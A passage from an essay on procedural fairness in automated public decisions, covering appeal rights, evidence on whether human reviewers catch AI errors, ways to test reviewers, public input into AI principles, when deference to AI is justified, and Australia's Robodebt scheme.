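The experiments support rights that people can invoke, such as appeals, more than background safeguards, such as audits and supervision. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued an appeal more than twice as highly as a bias audit, and supervision produced no detectable gain in the loan experiment or in Martin and Waldman's surveys. Local Law 144 and the AI Act's oversight rules may therefore do little to increase acceptance, even if they work well.

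Audits may still be justified, because an audit may reveal a bias that no single applicant could discover from her own rejection. If the employer then fixes the system, fewer people will be unfairly rejected. Vignette experiments cannot measure that benefit because participants judge the audit itself, not the decisions that follow from it.

Legal rights may also achieve less than the experiments suggest. Participants in Germany read the reasons in the refusal letter. Under the GDPR, people may have to know that they can ask for an explanation, then request one and wait for an answer. The Digital Services Act is closer to the experiments because platforms must send their reasons without being asked. A city that wants the gain in perceived fairness should also send its reasons unprompted, even where the law doesn't require it.

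We also know little about how these rights affect behaviour. The field trials on speeding fines and Facebook posts tested messages about enforcement, not legal rights to a hearing or an appeal. When a country introduces these rights at different times for different agencies, researchers could study them directly by comparing how many people pay, appeal or reapply at each one.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

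Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human oversight as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for it and found that people generally cannot do the oversight expected of them. Green also found that the policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable, while allowing agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

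*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether oversight appeals to people and how it affects accuracy. In autumn 2021, 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American teenagers had done in a maths test. For each block of five teenagers, they chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. Some participants had to submit the estimate they received, while others could adjust it first.

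| Measure | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in own predictions (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error (percentile points) | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The chance to adjust the estimates made people more willing to use the model and more confident in their predictions, but slightly less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the worst quarter of the estimates (60% against 64%), and made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

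The loss of accuracy was small, at about 3%. Participants missed the largest errors because they saw only the nine facts about each teenager that the model used, such as family background and favourite subject. If a teenager did far better than those facts suggested, nothing on the screen would have shown it. The study is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer with no additional information adds little, but weak evidence about reviewers who know something the model does not, such as an official who has spoken to an applicant. It also measured whether people making predictions would use a model, not whether the people affected by the decisions would accept them.

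Reviewers do not automatically follow a machine's recommendations, either. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second study, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A third study, with civil servants, did not find this bias. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit investigations, and the researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert.

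*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found that they trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these may correct the AI's mistakes, but they may also overrule it when it is right.

The timing of the AI's advice can matter too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. An agency could therefore have officials record a provisional decision before they see the AI's. People may also regard this as fairer, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave their highest ratings to a procedure in which the official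 always analysed the case independently.

### Evidence from real decisions

Field studies give a more favourable, though mixed, picture of human judgement than laboratory studies do. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well overall but gave over 70% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

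The officers therefore did not simply follow the scores. But the study does not show that they corrected errors, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university did not use the score as a cutoff. An official who gets a minute per file and a recommendation to refuse has much less to base a decision on.

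Child welfare offers more direct evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues on workers who decided which hotline calls to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the risk score displayed was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calls about Black and white children led to investigations at different rates. Workers using their own judgement narrowed that gap to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone.

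Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where a reform recommended default bail conditions based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override AI recommendations and that some judges outperform the algorithm, apparently because they use relevant information it lacks. The review also stresses that high-quality evidence is scarce.

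These findings are consistent if review works best when the reviewer knows something the machine does not. In the rent case, an official who sees only the income figure and the city's limit will uphold the AI's refusal. If the woman has explained her back wages and the official reads her explanation, the official has information that could change the decision. A right to be heard may therefore make human oversight more effective as well as making the process seem fairer.

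### A popular safeguard that may protect little

A brief review by a judge closed the human–AI fairness gap in Chen and colleagues' court experiments. In Europe, adding an official can also take a decision outside Article 22, because it is no longer solely automated. So an agency can gain acceptance and avoid legal duties by paying someone to quickly approve refusals. That person may also take the blame for mistakes.

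In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, so a lender's final signature does not necessarily remove the customer's rights. The British Act treats a decision as fully automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement. Neither rule specifies how many mistakes a reviewer should catch.

Official descriptions can hide weaknesses in human oversight. One public register of government algorithms emphasises that caseworkers have the final say when they use a tool called Avola. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may treat the tool's output as objective or feel pressure from managers to follow it. In Britain, Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in the justice system and found no evaluation of a tool in use that tested whether human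 oversight worked.

Some people would defend having a human decision-maker even if that person caught no errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish two views of why it is valuable for people to be able to contest a decision. One is that it corrects mistakes, and the other is that it respects them, either as rational people who are owed an answer or as members of a community. On the second view, as on the relational account, an official who answers the woman in the rent case and takes responsibility for the refusal shows her respect even if the refusal stands. This would also explain why job seekers valued appeals just as much when the AI made few mistakes.

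The argument supports having an official who engages with the applicant, but not one who approves her refusal in a batch. An official who has never read her explanation cannot respond to it, and one who would miss a target by overturning the refusal is not really free to decide. Officials therefore need time, information and authority to show the respect that the relational account describes, much as they do to correct errors. Respect and accuracy can still conflict, because an attentive official might be less accurate than a machine. A city would then have to decide how many extra wrong refusals to accept in return for a human answer, which it can do only if it has measured both.

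### Testing the reviewers

Green proposes moving from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would then review and approve the case for it. The burden of proof would fall on the agency rather than on an applicant trying to show that human review failed.

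Agencies could also publish how often reviewers reverse the AI. There is a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report how many of their decisions they reverse after complaints. But a reversal rate is hard to interpret alone. Leaving aside correct refusals that a reviewer reverses by mistake, it depends on two things:

reversal rate = share of refusals that are wrong × share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch

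Suppose that two cities each refuse 400 applications a day. These numbers are invented:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the AI | 40 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 20% | 80% |
| Refusals reversed | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 32 | 2 |

Both cities would report a reversal rate of 2%, although City A leaves sixteen times as many people wrongly refused. To tell the cities apart, an inspector could add files with known mistakes to the reviewers' work and count how many the reviewers catch. With 100 such files, City A's detection rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from City B's. The files could be old or invented cases, so no real applicant suffers if a reviewer misses one.

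*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar training exercise, in which overseers practise on cases the system is known to have got wrong. It adds that overseers must know they may override the system, see its confidence level and face no career penalty for slowing the process down. An official whose manager counts files per hour may catch planted errors during a test week and then go back to approving everything, so inspectors should run the test continuously and without warning.

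A study of debt cases shows that researchers can measure review in this way. Courts may rule for a creditor by default when the person being sued does not respond, but someone still has to check the paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking such cases with and without an AI assistant. People using the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they generally worked faster. They were checking documents with the AI's help, not reviewing a decision it had made.

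Testing is harder when no answer is clearly correct. An inspector can establish whether an income was over the limit more easily than whether a university should have admitted a particular student. In such cases, inspectors could at least give reviewers the same file twice with different AI recommendations, as in the admissions study, to see whether the reviewers simply follow the recommendation.

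Publishing poor results might reduce acceptance. That would be appropriate if the review is poor, and it would give the city a reason to improve it. But people may not respond much to the results. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not value human involvement more when the AI made more mistakes, which suggests they were not thinking about how many mistakes a human would catch. Researchers could tell participants that a reviewer catches either 20% or 80% of wrong refusals, and test whether this changes how fair they think the process is.

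### A public say in the rules

Even perfect review would not help someone who objects to the rule itself. If the city counts back wages as income, the official and the AI will both be right to refuse the woman. She would need a say in how the city defines income, which a hearing on her own case cannot give her.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues for giving the public that kind of say over AI in general. The proposal builds on Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic that trains a model to follow written principles. Abiri accepts that written principles make a system easier to scrutinise, but objects that a private company chose them. A country's citizens would instead draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use it in training every leading model there. Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone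 principles with a document that explains its reasoning, published in January 2026 as *Claude's new constitution*. This may make the principles easier to debate, but it does not address Abiri's objection to a private company choosing them.

Abiri is concerned both with whether people see AI systems as legitimate and with whether the systems deserve to be seen that way. He calls the proposal a thought experiment and offers no evidence that it would make people more willing to accept decisions. Other work gives reasons to expect some effect. Leventhal counted representativeness among the criteria of a fair procedure, and people in Fulay and colleagues' experiment trusted a lost vote more after learning about others' experiences. But one resident among millions has almost no influence on a national constitution, and most people would take no part in drafting it. Someone refused help with her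 rent may not care that an assembly approved the model's principles five years earlier.

General principles such as "be fair to applicants" also leave most practical questions open, including whether back wages count and how many wrong refusals a city should tolerate to avoid one wrong payment. Members of the public can make such choices, as Bansak and Paulson's respondents did when they weighed crime against wrongful jailing. A city could put these questions to a panel that includes people who have applied for help, publish the answers and build them into the software. A majority might still choose a rule that is harsh on a small group, so individuals would still need the right to challenge decisions about them.

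## Does a fair procedure justify deferring to AI?

A fair procedure does not by itself justify deferring to AI, which means treating its decision as settling what to do even when one disagrees. A fair procedure can make the decision seem legitimate, but whether people should defer also depends on how often the system is wrong, who authorised it and whether anyone can check the reasons for its decisions. Few studies isolate deference, because people also follow AI for other reasons.

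### Three reasons to follow a decision

Suppose the city's AI tells the woman in the rent case that the city paid her $600 too much last year and wants it back. She might pay because she thinks the AI is probably right. She might think it is wrong but pay because she believes the city has the right to settle such questions. Or she might pay because the city will otherwise take the money out of its next payment to her. The city's records would look the same in each case.

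Her reason for paying affects when she would stop. If she pays because she trusts the AI to be accurate, good evidence of a mistake should make her stop. If she believes the city is entitled to decide, she may pay despite that evidence, even if nobody would chase her for the money. If she fears the consequences of not paying, she will stop when the threat goes away. Most research on trust in AI concerns accuracy, whereas procedural justice research concerns perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to decide.

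*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of procedural justice research, describes a survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo of Californians who had dealt with legal authorities. A one standard deviation increase in how fairly people felt treated was associated with a 0.32 standard deviation increase in acceptance, but only a 0.06 increase in compliance. For trust in the authority, the figures were 0.46 and 0.12. Tyler and Huo thought fear of force or punishment explained the weaker link with compliance.

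Better evidence of deference comes from cases where people can refuse. Allan Lind and colleagues studied civil litigants in American federal courts who had to go through arbitration but could reject the award and demand a trial. Whether they accepted the award was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). This is a correlation, and because a trial costs money, some may have accepted awards they thought were wrong. But the study measured what people did when they had a real alternative, which hardly any research on AI decisions does.

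### Do people obey AI against their own judgement?

People sometimes follow an AI or a robot against their own judgement, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether fair treatment makes them do so. The most relevant one, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of giving reasons. It gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Before answering 12 of them, participants heard an answer that most people would reject. One group heard it from six actors posing as participants on a video call. Another heard it from a supposed AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A third heard the same AI add a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

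The AI influenced people more when it gave reasons (d = 0.80). Its influence then did not differ significantly from that of the six actors, but the groups, at about 41 people each, were too small to show that the two were equal. The scoring is also questionable, because the researchers counted answers as conforming when they were close to a baseline from a control group that heard no answers. Their interviews do support their interpretation, since several people who heard the reasons described the AI as a guide, while those who heard only its answers tended to dismiss it.

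Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so participants were often going along with the actors without agreeing. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the one that did not. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" The actors seem to have made disagreement uncomfortable, while the AI's reasons persuaded people. Neither result shows deference to an authority, because the AI had no power to decide anything.

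*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes three earlier experiments with robots, which had mixed results. In one, the robots' opinions had no significant effect on people. In another, people conformed to a group of robots. In the third, children conformed but adults tended to resist.

People can be very willing to follow a robot's orders. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a robot give the instructions in a version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believe they are giving electric shocks to a learner who makes mistakes. Science in Poland reports that 90% of participants followed all the instructions, up to the tenth button on the shock machine. They may have been obeying the university that ran the experiment rather than the robot. Their obedience also does not show that the orders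 deserved to be obeyed, since Milgram's work showed that people obey orders they should refuse.

Researchers in this field have more often varied the machine's features than how fairly it treats people. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), for example, a short or a tall robot asked people to fill in a 300-question survey, and the researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. There seem to be few, if any, experiments in which an AI with real authority rules against someone's own judgement and the researchers vary whether that person gets a say, is given reasons or is treated courteously.

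Such an experiment could give people a task with small payments and have an AI referee sometimes rule against them. Some would get a hearing first, some would get reasons and some would get only the ruling. Everyone could then ignore the ruling privately and without penalty. To separate deference from trust in the AI's accuracy, the researchers would ask whether people thought the ruling was correct. If a hearing led more people to follow rulings they still thought were wrong, that would be evidence that fair procedure produces deference to AI.

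### Fair treatment of people who have been wronged

Even a clear result would show only that people regard the AI as legitimate, and they might be mistaken. MacCoun worries that authorities can use the appearance of fair procedure as an easy way to win people over and distract them from unfair outcomes. In one case a collaborator of his observed, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the plaintiff might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

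The settlement may have been good, and she may have been glad to be heard. But telling her story didn't change the terms, and she would probably have felt just as satisfied with poor ones.

Lind and other colleagues surveyed 996 people who had lost their jobs. Whether they sued was more closely related to how they felt they were treated when dismissed than to how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making people feel they were treated honestly and respectfully. Avoiding these lawsuits is good for everyone if they would have failed. But if an employer had broken the law, a worker who didn't sue because they were treated kindly gave up money the employer owed them.

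Tyler wrote in 2003 that his model of procedural justice "does not address normative issues concerning whether people ought to defer". An agency that cites his findings as a reason to obey its AI is therefore claiming more than he did.

*Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article, argues that a justice system that can pursue only perceived legitimacy or a reputation for just results should pursue the reputation. This would at least direct attention to outcomes, but a reputation for just results can also be undeserved, so someone still has to check the results.

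### Courtesy that costs nothing

AI could make MacCoun's problem worse because it lets an office give applicants attention while using little staff time. When an official spends half an hour listening to an applicant, the time is some evidence that the office cares about getting her case right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all benefit offices are careful and half are careless. If 90% of the careful ones hold hearings but only 30% of the careless ones do, because hearings are expensive, then an applicant who gets a hearing can be 75% confident that her office is careful:

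0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If AI makes hearings so easy to hold that 90% of the careless offices hold them too, the figure falls to 50%, and she can't tell from a hearing whether the office is careful. People who have spent their lives dealing with human officials may take a while to notice the change.

People may also rely on such signs more when they know little about the decision-maker. MacCoun describes experiments by Kees van den Bos, Lind and colleagues in which voice affected people less when they already knew whether an authority was trustworthy. Most applicants can't tell how reliable a new AI system is, so a polite hearing could influence them more than it should. Engel adds in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments have always tried to manage how people see them, and could now use AI to tailor the message to each person.

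This danger has limits. People tend to feel less respected by AI than by humans, so a courteous letter from a machine may be less likely to win them over. Cheap hearings also help honest agencies, which could then afford to ask every applicant about unusual income.

### Do people see through a sham?

Defenders of procedural justice can reply that people tend to find out when fairness is fake, and then trust the authority less than if it had never pretended to be fair. Some evidence supports this, since inviting people to speak and then ignoring them can backfire. MacCoun also describes research by Linda Skitka and David Houston in which people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair, however fair the trial had been.

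Other experiments are less reassuring. In *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), an experimenter openly expressed a bias in favour of another participant. People reacted more negatively to this only if the procedure also denied them a chance to give their opinion, so having a say seems to have offset the effect of the bias.

The experiment on late voice by Lind, Kanfer and Earley supports the same conclusion. Students who spoke too late to change the decision still felt they had more control over it than students who never spoke. The researchers warned that the effect would probably be stronger where an authority hides that it is ignoring people.

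These results suggest that people recognize a sham mainly when they have evidence about the outcome that is independent of the authority. A defendant's family may have such evidence, but someone whom an AI has refused for a plausible but false reason often won't. Clumsy wording is also unlikely to expose the false reason if the model writes good letters. Relying on applicants to detect unfairness that auditors could look for directly is therefore risky.

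### When would AI deserve deference?

Philosophers disagree about what gives people a duty to obey. If the city's AI decides benefit claims more accurately than its officials do, that accuracy matters more on some views than on others.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave accuracy a central role in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. He argued that an authority is normally justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by relying on their own judgment. A tax authority might qualify because most people want to pay their fair share but would calculate it badly. Its directive then replaces their own weighing of the reasons. Raz also held that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

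Beating the officials is not enough to pass this test. It gives the city a reason to use the AI, but the applicant has to ask whether following it serves her own reasons better than her own judgement would. She has reason not to take money that the rules reserve for others, and the AI probably knows the rules better than she does. But she knows more about her income. An average can hide this difference, as these invented figures show:

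| Applicants | Number | Wrong decisions by officials | Wrong decisions by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 900 | 80 | 10 |
| Irregular income | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The AI makes half as many mistakes overall but twice as many about people with irregular incomes. Raz allowed an authority's scope to vary by person and by question. An applicant with a steady wage might therefore have good reason to accept the AI's decision, while the woman with the back wages should check hers and appeal if it looks wrong. She could still let the AI settle how the rules apply to facts both sides agree on.

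On other views, the case for deferring depends on who gave the decision-maker its power. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires a statute for any interference with freedom or property, and requires that officials' appointments trace back through the government to parliament. Even the most accurate AI could fail to meet either requirement. Parliament could pass the statute, but nobody appoints a program to office or votes it out, so a minister or official would have to answer for what it does. German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise public power, but only with an explicit justification, such as their superior expertise. An AI's high accuracy might also count as a justification.

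Accuracy can also serve democracy. If a legislature sets an income limit and officials misapply it in one case in ten, an AI system that misapplies it in one case in twenty follows the voters' decision more faithfully. This argument works best for clear rules. When a decision depends on whether refusing someone would cause "hardship", whoever designs or chooses the AI may decide what hardship means.

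One of Engel's own experiments suggests how much that choice could matter. With Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, he gave four language models three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four tended to intervene in the first dilemma. In the other two, Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other models were willing. Telling the models which moral principles to follow changed some models' responses much more than others'. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and deciding benefit claims is different from resolving trolley problems. Still, two cities with the same law could treat applicants differently because they bought different software, a result no legislature would have chosen.

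Third, an authority must give reasons the public can examine and dispute. Abiri concedes that publishing a system's principles does little to show why it reached a particular decision. If the city refuses the woman because her income was over a published limit, she can dispute the figure, and her neighbours can campaign against the limit. Neither is possible if the city refuses her because of a pattern that a model found and nobody can explain, even if the model is usually right.

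Engel does not choose between these grounds and concludes that AI's effect on legitimacy depends on how governments use it. That seems right, but it gives the applicant little guidance. The case for deferring is strongest when a decision meets all three tests: the system is reliable for people like her, a law authorises its use, and she can see and challenge the reasons for the decision. Even then, she can repay the $600 for now and appeal, much as a losing party obeys a court order while asking a higher court to reverse it.

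### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed all three tests, and many people paid anyway. It used data matching and arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows what an automated authority can get people to do. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview in which a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, explains how it worked. The government compared the income that people on benefits had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period:

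assumed income per fortnight = income reported by employer / number of fortnights

Suppose someone earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. If her employer reported the income as covering the whole year, the system would spread it evenly, counting $500 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It could then treat benefits she had been entitled to as a debt.

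By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts, and staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the first letters. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Some of these people had received too much in benefits, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed. The Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt.

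Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how the department began taking money from people's benefits if they had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days. The department could also seize tax refunds and savings, and stop people from leaving the country. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people felt pressure to borrow or draw on their retirement savings to pay.

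The repayments did not show that people accepted the debts. Some people paid out of fear rather than deference, and the department docked other people's benefits without their choosing to pay. The department judged the scheme by the reviews it completed and the money it saved. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

On Raz's view, recipients had no reason to let the system settle what they owed, because it did not use the facts that determined the debt. The system also lacked legal authority. Approval by elected ministers was not enough, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The notices did not explain the calculation, so they gave recipients no reasons to examine.

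Robodebt also tests the claim that people discover unfairness. They discovered it quickly, and newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts within about four months of the full launch in September 2016. Yet the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Tribunal members had cancelled some debts because averaging did not prove that the money was owed, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department corrected those cases while continuing to use the method on everyone else.

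Those complaints came from people who had received curt, confusing letters. A patient AI could have relied on the same calculation but thanked each person for their time, asked about their work history and sent a clear, sympathetic explanation of a debt they did not owe. It would have caught many of the mistakes if it had used their answers. Otherwise, more people might have paid without complaint, and the scandal might have taken longer to emerge.

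The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to inspect the rules and algorithms. It also recommends that the agency not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. That would protect people from paying a mistaken debt before anyone has checked it. Repayments would also be better evidence of acceptance, because people could challenge a debt without losing part of their income while they waited.
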